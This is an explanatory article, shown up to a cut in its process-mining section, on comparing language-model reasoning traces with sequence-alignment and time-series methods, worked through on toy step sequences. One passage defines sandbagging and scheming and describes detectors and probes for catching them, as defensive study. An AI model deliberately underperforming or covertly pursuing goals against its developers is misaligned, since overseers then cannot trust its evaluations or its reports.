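# Reasoning traces as time series: comparing them and detecting anomalies

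## What is a reasoning trace, and how does it become a time series?

A reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between receiving a task and giving its answer. Models built to write such text, known as reasoning models, became common in late 2024. Anthropic described them as models that "show their working" in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). OpenAI's models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller) for this reasoning, according to the company's developer guide, *Reasoning models*.

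A reasoning trace has an order, so an analyst can treat it as a time series, a list of measurements in which position matters. Time is counted in tokens or steps, not seconds. Other fields have long had methods for comparing ordered records. Speech engineers match recordings of one word spoken at different speeds, geneticists align DNA sequences, and process-mining specialists compare a business's event logs with the procedure its staff should have followed. The same methods might reveal a change in how a language model reached its answer even when the answer looks ordinary.

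### What a model produces, and what outsiders can see

A language model generates text one token at a time. At position $t$ it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and everything written so far. Software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle. The probability of a whole trace $y$ is the product of these next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

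$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it tends to write different traces when given the same prompt twice. To compute the probabilities, it passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a hidden state. The written text includes only the token drawn from each distribution and none of the hidden states.

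When a model uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, the record has more parts. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent run as the task instruction followed by one triple per step: a thought, an action such as a tool call, and the resulting observation. The observations come from the environment, so a sudden change during a run may be due only to a long web page.

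Outsiders often cannot get the raw trace. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns it for the Claude models. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models and offers an optional summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series. One motive is to stop rivals from training their own models on the traces, a practice called distillation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* still argued for protecting exact reasoning traces. The companies themselves keep access to the traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of full agent runs, including chains of thought, among its internal protections.

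A summary is a poor substitute for the raw trace in this kind of work. Another model has chosen what to merge and drop, so the summary's length and number of steps may not match the original's. Researchers who need the exact text can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, services that host the company's open-weight gpt-oss models should return the raw trace unless a request excludes it.

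### Four ways to turn a trace into a sequence

Raw text is awkward to compare directly because two traces can express the same reasoning step in different words. Researchers therefore measure something along each trace and compare the ordered values, which form a trajectory. Four kinds of measurement are common.

| Sequence | Keeps | Discards | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number per token | Small rises and falls in the model's confidence | What the words mean | Token probabilities |
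| A label per step | The kind of each step and the order of the kinds | The content of a step, and whether it is correct | Text only |
| A vector per step | Degrees of similarity between steps | Readability, and much of the detail inside a step | Model weights for hidden states; text only for vectors from a separate model |
| A probability distribution over answers at each point | When an answer forms, and how firmly | The route to the answer | The ability to continue the trace from any cut, plus token probabilities or many samples |

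Anthropic uses the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 as an example. The summarized trace mentions Euclid's algorithm and then shows three divisions: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The answer is 21. Suppose a model also checks the result before answering, by noting that 21 × 51 = 1071, 21 × 22 = 462, and 51 and 22 share no factor greater than 1.

For a number per token, the simplest measurement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.9, the values would be 0.01, 0.69 and 0.11, with a spike where the model was least sure. Entropy is an alternative that measures how spread out the whole distribution was, whichever token came up:

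$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

This measurement needs the probability of every token $v$ in the vocabulary, while the first needs only one probability. Both give a confidence signal. Someone who has only the text can use a second model to compute probabilities, but these measure how predictable the text is to the second model, not how confident the first model was.

Labeling each step gives a coarser series. With P for plan, C for compute, V for verify and A for answer, the sum above becomes PCCCVA. The string is easy to read, and a program can compare thousands like it. But a mistaken division, such as 147 = 6 × 21 + 0, gets the same C as a correct one.

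A step can also be represented by a vector instead of a single number or a label. A researcher with the model's weights can average the hidden states over the step's tokens, or use the hidden state at its last token. A researcher without the weights can pass the step's text through an embedding model, a separate network that gives similar passages similar vectors. Only the hidden states come from the computation that produced the trace. Embeddings take less computation and work for any text, but they describe the wording, so the correct and the mistaken division would probably have very similar vectors.

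The last option is to track the probability of each candidate answer. The researcher cuts the trace after each step, makes the model answer immediately and records the probabilities. In the example, 21 might have a probability of 0.3 after the plan and 0.98 after the third division. If it was already 0.98 after the plan, the later steps changed little about the answer. If token probabilities are unavailable, the researcher can sample many answers at each cut and count them, but twenty samples after each of six steps means 120 extra generations. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so it suits arithmetic problems better than requests for advice.

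### Three toy traces

Three short label sequences will serve as test cases from here on:

- X = PCVA
- Y = PCCCVA
- Z = PVCA

In trace X, the model plans, computes once, verifies and answers. Trace Y is the same except that computing takes three steps. In trace Z, the model verifies before it computes, as when it tries Euclid's algorithm on 12 and 8 before applying it to the numbers in the problem.

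Most readers would say that Y is closer to X than Z is, because Y has the same shape and only takes longer in the middle. Simple measures give conflicting results. A count of labels favours Z, because X and Z contain exactly the same letters and X and Y do not. Comparing position by position also favours Z, which differs from X in two places. Y also differs in two places (its third and fourth letters are C where X has V and A), and it has two extra letters at the end. A count of neighbouring pairs favours Y, which contains all of X's pairs (PC, CV and VA), while Z contains none of them. Sequence alignment, which matches the elements of two sequences while preserving their order, is designed to handle such stretching and reordering in a principled way.

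### Segmentation and labelling

Labels and step vectors, unlike the number per token, require the analyst to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Some researchers cut at sentences or paragraph breaks, and others ask a language model to find the boundaries. Suppose the three divisions in the sum above are in one paragraph. Cutting by paragraph gives PCVA, while cutting by line gives PCCCVA. The same text has then produced both X and Y, and any distance between them comes from where the analyst cut.

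Labelling also requires deciding which kinds of step exist. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 activities for mathematical work, such as "Formulate Strategy", "Apply Known Formula" and "Check Validity", and has a general-purpose language model both cut the traces and label the pieces. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies open-ended questions about careers, money and relationships, and labels each step by the value it appeals to, using four root categories (social, practical, protective and personal) with 11 subcategories. Under that scheme every line of the divisor sum would probably be labelled "practical", and the labels would no longer show that X, Y and Z differ in order.

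Fang and colleagues refined their label definitions over 78 rounds. In each round, three language models each labelled 100 sampled traces. Whenever agreement between a pair fell below 70%, another model inspected the disagreements and rewrote the definitions. Replacing abstract phrases such as "social harmony" with concrete triggers, such as particular verbs, helped most. Average agreement between pairs of models ended above 83%. The paper gives the starting figure as below 40% in one place and below 50% in another, but either would make the first version of the labels too unreliable for comparisons.

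Two labellers who agree on 83% of steps will still often label a whole trace differently. If their disagreements were independent, they would give identical labels to a six-step trace about 33% of the time (0.83 to the sixth power), and to a 20-step trace about 2% of the time. Real disagreements probably cluster in the ambiguous steps, which would make the actual rates higher. Using a single labeller doesn't remove the noise either. A model that labelled the same responses twice, with random sampling switched on, matched itself only a little over 80% of the time. So part of any measured difference between two traces comes from the labelling. This part belongs to the noise floor, the difference to expect when nothing that matters has changed. Labellers can also agree on a wrong label, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

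Lee and colleagues tested indirectly how much the choice of labelling model matters. They used the labelled sequences to compute a reward for training a smaller model, then repeated the training with different labelling models. With three different labellers, the trained models scored 49.8%, 49.8% and 50.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and scores on the other benchmarks changed little. They concluded that the labelling step is robust. However, the labellers could have produced quite different labels and still led to similar scores if the reward had only a weak influence, and the comparison includes no run without the reward to measure that influence.

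### Three kinds of question, and the terms they need

Once traces are sequences of labels, an analyst can compare two of them. Fang and colleagues took a model's response to a question, added an irrelevant fact about the user to the prompt, and measured the distance between the new sequence of labels and the old one. This method does not require a correct answer or examples of bad reasoning, but the distance alone cannot show which trace went wrong, or whether either did.

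A trace can also be compared with a model of normal traces instead of with another trace. Process mining calls this conformance checking, and *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes its two inputs as an event log of what happened and a process model of what should have happened. For example, a rule that verification must follow computation accepts X and Y and rejects Z. The result depends on how good the rule is, and Z may be a sensible way to work. Lee and colleagues derived a process model from each single trace and checked a stronger model's trace against it, which comes close to comparing two traces.

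The analyst can also train a classifier on labelled examples. Liu and colleagues built 63,484 agent runs, half normal and half with a deliberate fault such as a flawed thought, a pointless loop or a failure to stop. They trained a model to output a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. Because they had planted the faults, they knew the right output for every run. Human reviewers of 500 samples agreed with the fault's category 96.2% of the time and with its location 94.5%. A weakness of this method is that faults that arise on their own may not resemble planted ones.

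The usual score for a detector of this sort is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Say a detector gives two abnormal traces scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal traces scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The abnormal trace has the higher score in three of the four abnormal-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Such a detector might look for context contamination, which is material in a model's input, such as earlier errors or irrelevant personal details, that changes its reasoning when it should not. It might also look for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. Scheming is broader and means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what developers or users intend. A scheming model might sandbag, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games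 for Sandbagging*, point out that careless training could also produce hidden underperformance, so finding underperformance does not establish scheming. In their audit, they compared methods that read only a model's text with probes, which are simple classifiers that work on its hidden states.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace makes this analysis harder, and cutting, labelling or comparing it more carefully cannot make it faithful. Fang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "externally expressed reasoning trajectories, not hidden model cognition".

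## How do methods from speech and genomics line up two traces?

The best-known methods for lining up two sequences are edit distance, dynamic time warping, Needleman-Wunsch and Smith-Waterman. Programmers, speech engineers and molecular biologists developed them for different problems, but all four use nearly the same computation. The steps of one trace go down the side of a grid, and the steps of the other go across the top. A simple rule calculates each cell's value from the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally above and to the left. One cell, usually the last, then holds the distance or score, and the path to that cell shows which steps correspond.

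With this technique, called dynamic programming, the analyst doesn't have to try every route separately. Even two short traces like X (PCVA) and Y (PCCCVA) have 1,289 possible routes, and traces with hundreds of steps have vastly more.

### Edit distance

Levenshtein (1965), in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*, studied codes for messages that can lose, gain or flip bits on the way. The smallest number of such errors that turns one string into another is the edit distance between them. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, showed how to compute it efficiently, with spelling correction as one application. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ steps of trace $a$ and the first $j$ steps of trace $b$. Then

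$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j-1) + c(a_i, b_j) & \text{keep or change a step} \\ D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{delete a step} \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert a step} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 for two identical labels and 1 otherwise. The boundary values are $D(0,0) = 0$, $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$, because turning an empty trace into one with $j$ steps takes $j$ insertions. Here is the full grid for X (down the side) and Y (across the top), with one cheapest route in bold:

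| | start | P | C | C | C | V | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| P | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | **0** | **1** | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| V | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 3 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **2** |

The bottom-right cell gives a distance of 2. The bold route moves sideways twice, once for each inserted C.

The distance between X and Z (PVCA) is also 2, because X becomes Z either by changing C to V and V to C, or by deleting the C and reinserting it after the V. Edit distance therefore gives the extra work in Y and the reordered work in Z the same score, although most readers would call Y closer to X.

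A variant in Wagner and Fischer's paper shows why. If changing a step adds 2 to the distance, the same as a deletion plus an insertion, the distance is the sum of the two traces' lengths minus twice the length of the longest sequence of steps that both contain in the same order. X and Y share all of PCVA, which gives 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. X and Z share only three steps, such as PVA, which gives 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. The distance counts unmatched steps, regardless of why they are unmatched. If the analyst also allowed swapping two neighbouring steps and counted each swap as 1, X and Z would be only 1 apart, and Z would be closer to X than Y is.

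The computing time grows with the product of the two lengths. Aligning two traces of 2,000 steps each requires filling about 4 million cells, which is quick, but comparing every pair among 1,000 such traces requires about 2 trillion.

### Dynamic time warping

Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, wanted a computer to recognise a word at any speaking speed. Speakers do not slow down evenly. They may draw out one vowel and rush the rest, so stretching the whole recording by a constant factor doesn't work. Sakoe and Chiba measured the sound in ten frequency bands every 18 milliseconds, which turned each word into a sequence of vectors, and let one vector match several neighbours in the other recording. In its plainest form, the rule for dynamic time warping (DTW) is

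$$D(i,j) = c(a_i, b_j) + \min \{ D(i-1,\,j-1),\; D(i-1,\,j),\; D(i,\,j-1) \}$$

with $D(1,1) = c(a_1, b_1)$. The route has to start with both first steps and end with both last steps, and it never goes backwards. As with edit distance, the time grows with the product of the lengths.

DTW differs from edit distance mainly in its sideways and downward moves. In edit distance, these moves insert or delete a step and always add 1 to the distance. In DTW, they match a step again, to the next step in the other trace, and add only the difference between the two labels. The single C in X can therefore match all three Cs in Y without adding anything, so the distance between X and Y is 0. The distance between X and Z is 2, because if their Cs are matched to each other, the V in each trace has to match a different label, and if they aren't, each C has to match a different label.

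So Y is closer to X under DTW, as intuition suggests. But the distance would still be 0 if Y had 50 computing steps instead of three. When the steps are labels, DTW can't detect a model repeating one kind of step. It does detect a cycle between two labels, though weakly. PCVCVA is 1 away from X under DTW and 2 under edit distance, and each further cycle of computing and verifying adds 1 to the DTW distance and 2 to the edit distance. A study that relies on DTW alone can therefore miss repetition. Fang and colleagues, who use DTW to detect reordered steps, report it beside a second score that also depends on how often each label occurs.

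DTW is not a metric, the mathematical term for a distance that behaves like distance on a map. In a metric, different objects are never 0 apart, but DTW gives 0 between X and Y. A detour through a third object also can't be shorter than the direct route. For the traces P, PC and PCCC, DTW gives 1 from P to PC and 0 from PC to PCCC, but 3 from P directly to PCCC. Search and clustering programs that use the detour rule to skip comparisons can therefore return the wrong neighbours. Edit distance avoids this problem if its costs are symmetric and every edit that changes something has a positive cost, since Wagner and Fischer noted that it is then a metric.

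In early work on speech recognition, Sakoe and Chiba warned that too much flexibility in stretching makes different words hard to tell apart, and they limited it in two ways. One is the warping window, which allows step $i$ to match step $j$ only if $|i - j| \le r$. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that the window also saves time, reducing the work from the product of the two lengths to roughly the shorter length times the width of the window. The window must be at least as wide as the difference in length, or no route reaches the last cell. X and Y need $r \ge 2$, and their distance at $r = 2$ is still 0, so the window alone does not expose the repetition.

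The slope constraint limits how many sideways moves can follow one another. In one setting that Sakoe and Chiba tested, a diagonal move must come between any two sideways moves in the same direction. The C in X can then match only two of the three Cs, and the distance between X and Y rises to 1. Under this setting, no valid route exists if one trace is more than about twice as long as the other. That limit was reasonable for two recordings of one word, but the lengths of two correct reasoning traces for the same problem can easily differ by more.

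A third remedy is to penalize stretching itself. *Dynamic Programming Variations in Automatic Speech Recognition* compares several such schemes. In one, raising a parameter reduces how much the time scale can be distorted. Another multiplies the distance between matched labels by a constant that depends on the direction of the move, but this can't help with repeated labels, because their distance is 0 and any multiple of 0 is 0. Adding a fixed penalty for each sideways or downward move works better. With a penalty of 0.5, X and Y are 1 apart and X and Z remain 2 apart, so Y is still nearer. The trace with 50 computing steps is now 24.5 away from X. With a penalty of 1, X and Y are 2 apart and the tie from edit distance returns.

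### Needleman-Wunsch and Smith-Waterman

Needleman and Wunsch (1970), in *A General Method Applicable to the Search for Similarities*, wanted to find out whether two proteins have a common evolutionary origin. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and mutations replace, insert or delete some of them over the generations. Needleman and Wunsch rewarded matches instead of adding up costs, and subtracted a penalty for each gap. They filled the grid backwards from the ends of the chains. The version in use today runs forwards, and Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Checking for a Medical Training Process*, applied it to logs of medical students practising a catheter insertion:

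$$F(i,j) = \max \{ F(i-1,\,j-1) + s(a_i, b_j),\; F(i-1,\,j) - g,\; F(i,\,j-1) - g \}$$

Here $s$ is the score for pairing two steps and $g$ is the gap penalty. The starting value is $F(0,0) = 0$, and the borders are $F(i,0) = -ig$ and $F(0,j) = -jg$.

Let a match score +1, a mismatch −1 and each gap −1. X and Y have four matches and two gaps, so they score 2. The best sequence alignment of X and Z leaves C without a partner on both sides:

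| X | P | C | V | – | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | P | – | V | C | A |

Three matches and two gaps give a total of 1. Pairing the steps position by position would give two matches and two mismatches, for a total of 0.

Y is therefore closer to X, but only with this gap penalty. With a penalty of 2 per gap, both pairs score 0. Raising it to 3 lowers the score for X and Y to −2 but leaves X and Z at 0, so Z is closer. Needleman and Wunsch found a similar dependence in proteins and wrote that whether a relationship is significant "depends solely upon the cell and operation values chosen". Matching 63 amino acids between two related proteins, whale myoglobin and human β-hemoglobin, required at least 35 gaps. When they set the gap penalty equal to the value of one match, the best result had 42 matches and four gaps.

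They also estimated how high a score chance alone would produce. They shuffled one of the proteins ten times, scored each shuffled version against the other protein, and counted how many standard deviations the real score lay above the average shuffled score. For myoglobin and hemoglobin, the real score was 4.1 standard deviations above that average under the simplest scoring and 8.5 with partial credit for similar amino acids and a gap penalty. For ribonuclease and lysozyme, which they did not expect to be related, six of seven scoring schemes found no significant similarity.

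An analyst could shuffle the steps of a trace in the same way to separate the effect of order from the effect of which labels occur. But this test would be too easy to pass. Nearly every trace begins with planning and ends with an answer, so even two traces on unrelated problems would probably align better in their original order than when shuffled.

Smith and Waterman (1981), in *Identification of Common Molecular Subsequences*, looked for the most similar pair of segments inside two long molecules. Altschul and colleagues, in *Basic local alignment search tool* (1990), the paper that introduced the search program BLAST, call such a comparison local. Needleman-Wunsch is global: it optimises the match over the full length, even if that includes long stretches with little in common. For a fixed penalty per missing step, the Smith-Waterman rule is

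$$H(i,j) = \max \{ 0,\; H(i-1,\,j-1) + s(a_i, b_j),\; H(i-1,\,j) - g,\; H(i,\,j-1) - g \}$$

with zeros along both borders. The added 0 lets a comparison start afresh wherever the score would become negative. The result is the largest value anywhere in the grid, and the matching segments lie on the route back from there to the nearest 0.

With the same scores as before, X and Y get 3, from the shared segment CVA. Extending the segment to include P would gain 1 point but lose 2 for the extra Cs. X and Z get only 1, because each further match requires at least one gap. In Smith and Waterman's example, a mismatch subtracted a third of a point and a gap of $k$ elements subtracted $1 + k/3$. The best segments of two short RNA sequences were GCCAUUG and GCCUCG, which scored 3.3 with five matches, one mismatch and one gap.

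Local comparison suits long traces that have one episode in common, such as the same mistake. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) uses it to match steps in a model's solution to a competition problem with steps in an expert's. Only the best-matching segment affects the score, so two traces with similar middles can score high even if they reach opposite conclusions.

### The same traces under four methods

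The last column of this table compares X with a trace that has one planning step, 50 computation steps, a verification step and an answer. Smaller numbers mean the two traces are more alike for edit distance and DTW, but less alike for the other two methods.

| Method | X and Y | X and Z | X and 50 computing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 2 | 2 | 49 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 2 | 0 |
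| Needleman-Wunsch | 2 | 1 | −45 |
| Smith-Waterman | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Edit distance and Needleman-Wunsch detect the runaway computation, and the other two do not. The method determines what counts as a difference, so the analyst has to choose it before looking at the results. Plain DTW is a poor choice for finding out whether a model is stuck in a loop. It is a good choice for finding out whether a model has started checking before computing, if the length of each phase doesn't matter.

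Some researchers ignore order. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares traces that multilingual models write, scores each step by its similarity to the closest match anywhere in the other trace. Several steps can share the same match, so two traces can express the same content in steps of different sizes. On the toy labels, X, Y and Z match one another perfectly, because every label in one trace occurs somewhere in the others. Ignoring order is useful if the steps are independent and could come in any order, but it prevents an analyst from detecting verification that happens before there is anything to verify.

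### Substitution costs, gap penalties and length

Giving every mismatch the same penalty is crude. Wagner and Fischer pointed out that a typist is much more likely to hit S instead of A than Y instead of A, and that the penalties could reflect this. Steps in a trace can be treated the same way. Checking a division involves computing, so an analyst might set the penalty for a mismatch between C and V at 0.5. The edit distance between X and Z then falls to 1 while X and Y stay 2 apart, so Z becomes the nearer trace. Under DTW, Z is also 1 away, but Y is still nearer at 0.

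If each step is a vector, the cost can come from the vectors themselves. *Adaptive Semantic Branching* (2026) applies DTW to two reasoning traces with the cost

$$c(i,j) = 1 - \cos(e(a_i), e(b_j))$$

where $e$ is the embedding of a step. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so steps with similar wording cost little to match. No one has to define labels, but the correct and the mistaken division in the divisor example would match at almost no cost.

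The method then uses the result to find where two traces part ways. Every step of one trace gets a similarity $s_i$ to its best partner on the DTW route. For each possible cut after step $k$ of $m$, let $\mu_1$ be the average similarity up to the cut and $\mu_2$ the average after it. The program scores the cut as

$$J(k) = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)\,\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{m}\left(1 - \tfrac{k}{m}\right)}$$

The difference is large where similar steps are followed by dissimilar ones, and the square root gives more weight to cuts near the middle. If four steps have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, $J$ is 0.30 for a cut after the second step and 0.17 for the other two cuts. A location like this is often more useful than a single distance because a person can read the text there.

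A fixed gap penalty per missing step treats a digression of 20 steps as 20 differences, although it may be one event. An affine gap penalty has one penalty for opening a gap and a smaller one for each step in it, such as $1 + k/3$ for a gap of $k$ steps in Smith and Waterman's example. With that penalty in the Needleman-Wunsch comparison, and matches and mismatches still at +1 and −1, X and Y score 2.33 because their two extra steps form one gap. X and Z score 0.33 because their gaps are in two places. The difference between the two scores doubles from 1 to 2. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) combines affine gaps with sentence embeddings to reward a model for reasoning like a reference, while *oMeBench* (2025), a chemistry benchmark, applies a fixed penalty for each skipped step.

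Longer traces can differ in more places, so most researchers divide the distance by some measure of length. Sakoe and Chiba divided by the sum of the two lengths. They counted a diagonal move twice, since it uses one element from each recording, so the weights along any path add up to exactly that sum. Applied to edit distance, the same division gives 0.20 for X and Y (2/10) and 0.25 for X and Z (2/8), which breaks the tie in favour of Y. Nguyen and colleagues instead report the percentage of positions in the sequence alignment where both traces have the same activity. By that measure, X and Y are 67% identical and X and Z are 60% identical.

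Dividing by length can make an important difference easy to miss, since two traces of 200 steps that differ only by one reordered pair have a normalised edit distance of 0.005, even if that was the step that mattered. Versteeg, Schneider and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced Playback of Automated Service Emulation Models Using Entropy Analysis*, describe a similar problem with software that imitates a server by finding the recorded request most similar to each incoming one and replaying the old response. In their example, a request to search for the name Schneider was closest to a recorded request to add Schneider, because the long name and the identification number matched and only the single letter naming the operation differed. They fixed this by giving more weight to character positions that vary little between messages, which tend to hold the operation. Traces have no such fixed positions,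 but an analyst could give extra weight to rare labels such as backtracking, so that hundreds of routine computing steps do not outweigh them.

### Lining up many traces at once

A researcher who samples 50 traces for one problem may want to see all of them side by side. A multiple sequence alignment puts each trace in its own row and inserts gaps until corresponding steps share a column. For the toy traces, one solution is:

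| X | P | C | – | – | V | – | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | P | C | C | C | V | – | A |
| Z | P | – | – | – | V | C | A |

All three traces share P, V and A but differ in the amount and timing of computation. Taking the majority in each column and dropping the gaps gives the consensus PCVA, which happens to be X.

The exact method for finding the best arrangement needs a grid with one dimension per sequence, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of sequences. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases. Programs therefore take shortcuts. *MUSALS* (Light, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) groups sequences by edit distance into a tree, then merges them from the leaves upwards, starting with the most similar. At each merge, it aligns one representative from each group using Needleman-Wunsch and copies the resulting gaps to the other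 members.

An early mistake in such a procedure is permanent. In the toy example, X is 2 edits from both Y and Z, so edit distance doesn't determine which to merge with X first. Suppose a program starts with X and Z and pairs them position by position, which takes no more edits than using gaps. C and V then share a column twice, and adding Y later cannot separate them. Light and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of progressive methods, along with sensitivity to the chosen scores. The problem is worst for sequences that differ a lot, as sampled reasoning traces often do.

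### Counting motifs

Motif counting compares traces without deciding which step corresponds to which. The analyst slides a window of fixed length along each trace and counts the patterns that appear. With a window of three steps, X contains PCV and CVA, Y contains PCC, CCC, CCV and CVA, and Z contains PVC and VCA. X shares one pattern with Y and none with Z. The count doesn't depend on where a pattern occurs, and it takes one pass through each trace instead of a grid for every pair.

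Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used this method to study how training changes reasoning. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles only and tested it on hard mathematics. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct solutions. In a variant of this second stage, correct solutions earned a bonus if their reasoning was unusual.

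A program split each trace into spans of roughly 80 to 250 tokens, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". A small classifier gave each span one of nine labels: plan, set up, enumerate, hypothesize, compute, check, backtrack, summarize or other. The classifier was trained on 35,000 spans labelled by larger language models, whose labels agreed 86% of the time. Against their consensus, it scored 0.80 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every label equally.

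The team extracted patterns of 2 to 15 labels and reported two in detail. The shorter is check, compute, check, and the longer is check, compute, check, compute, check. The table gives the average number of times each pattern appears per trace on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training | Pattern of three | Pattern of five | Problems solved |
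|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16% |
| Imitation | 0.57 | 0.17 | 23% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.40 | 0.58 | 29% |
| The same, with the novelty bonus | 1.00 | 0.38 | 36% |

Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning builds longer chains of computing and checking but suppresses the moves that help a model recover from a wrong approach. Hypothesizing fell from 2.0 to 0.6 spans per trace, and backtracking fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus restored all of the lost backtracking and part of the lost hypothesizing. The best model had fewer long chains than the one trained without the bonus, so a higher count of these patterns does not by itself indicate better reasoning.

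The counts make the evidence for longer chains look stronger than it is, because reinforcement learning also raised the number of computing spans from 4.6 to 8.1 per trace and of checking spans from 4.0 to 5.6. With more of both, the patterns would become more frequent even if the model placed its steps at random. Needleman and Wunsch's shuffling test would show how much of the increase is due to order, but the paper does not report such a test. Labelling errors add to the uncertainty, especially for the longer pattern, which requires five correct labels in a row.

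The link between recovery moves and success is based on few traces. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that no other model solved. On these problems, 3 of its 24 successful traces contained a pattern with both hypothesizing and backtracking, compared with 8 of its 488 failed ones. The pattern was much more common in the successful traces, but 21 of the 24 didn't have it.

Pattern counts depend on whether overlaps are allowed. The sequence "check, compute, check, compute, check" contains "check, compute, check" twice with overlaps and once without; the table excludes overlaps. Longer traces also have more room for every pattern, so the team divided by the number of window positions in its broader analysis, though the table gives plain counts per trace. A long run of checks would look like many small episodes of verification, so one of the team's broader categories counts two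 checks separated by a single step only if that step is not itself a check.

### Where the comparison with genes breaks down

Biologists line up two genes because they believe both descend from one ancestral gene. If the genes do share an ancestor, the alignment can be right or wrong about what happened. In a correct alignment, letters in the same column come from the same ancestral letter, and each gap marks a real insertion or deletion. Even in biology, shared ancestry needs evidence, and Needleman and Wunsch cautioned that similar sequences do not always have a common ancestor.

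Two traces sampled separately from the same prompt have no common ancestor. They may look alike because the same model generated both, or because the problem allows few approaches, but no step in one was copied from a step in the other. So if an algorithm tries to determine whether the second computation in Y corresponds to the only one in X, there is no true answer for it to recover.

The assumption holds in *Trace Reconstruction with Language Models* (2025), where the "traces" are noisy copies of one original sequence, so taking the majority in each column is a sensible way to estimate the original. The same procedure can go wrong with reasoning traces. If some samples solve a problem with algebra and others by checking cases, a majority vote can combine steps from both into a solution that no sample contains and that may not work. Reasoning traces come closest to sharing an ancestor when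 a researcher cuts one trace and has the model continue it several times. The part before the cut is identical in every continuation, so it needs no alignment.

Biologists also have agreed scores for replacing one amino acid with another. *Rapid and sensitive protein similarity searches* (1985) describes a matrix that gives high scores to replacements that occur often in evolution, and Light and colleagues use BLOSUM62, a standard matrix of the same kind. The scores come from observed proteins, and every laboratory works with the same 20 amino acids. But each research team defines its own labels for reasoning steps, so a matrix for one set of labels would be useless for the others. Estimating a matrix would also require many pairs of traces in which someone had already matched the steps.

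## How does process mining test a trace against a model of normal behaviour?

In conformance checking, an analyst compares a trace with a set of acceptable sequences instead of with one other trace, so two traces of different lengths can both count as normal. A process model defines this set. The analyst can write the model by hand or have a program build it from records of past cases.

### Event logs and process discovery

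Process mining starts from an event log. Each event needs at least a case identifier, an activity label and a timestamp (Dunzer, Stierle and colleagues, 2019, *Conformance checking*). For a reasoning trace, the case is one attempt at a problem, the activity is the label of a step, and the step number can replace the timestamp.

*Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen) uses a log of 1,391 reimbursement requests as its example. Staff register a request, examine it, check the ticket and decide, then pay, refuse or start again. The log contains 21 different sequences of these steps, and the most common one accounts for 455 requests.

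Process discovery builds a process model from such a log. The model specifies which activities can come next at each point, and therefore which complete sequences are possible. *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs*, by Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst, introduced the Inductive Miner, a widely used discovery method. It splits the activities into blocks based on which activities directly follow which others. The blocks can come one after another, exclude each other, run in parallel or repeat. It then splits each block in the same way.

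A discovery method can generalise too little or too much. A model that lists only the 21 observed sequences would reject the next slightly unusual request. What process miners call a flower model allows any activity at any time, so it accepts every sequence.

### Moves, fitness and precision

To check a trace, a program searches for the sequence allowed by the model that is most similar to the trace, and lines the two up. Each position is one of three moves:

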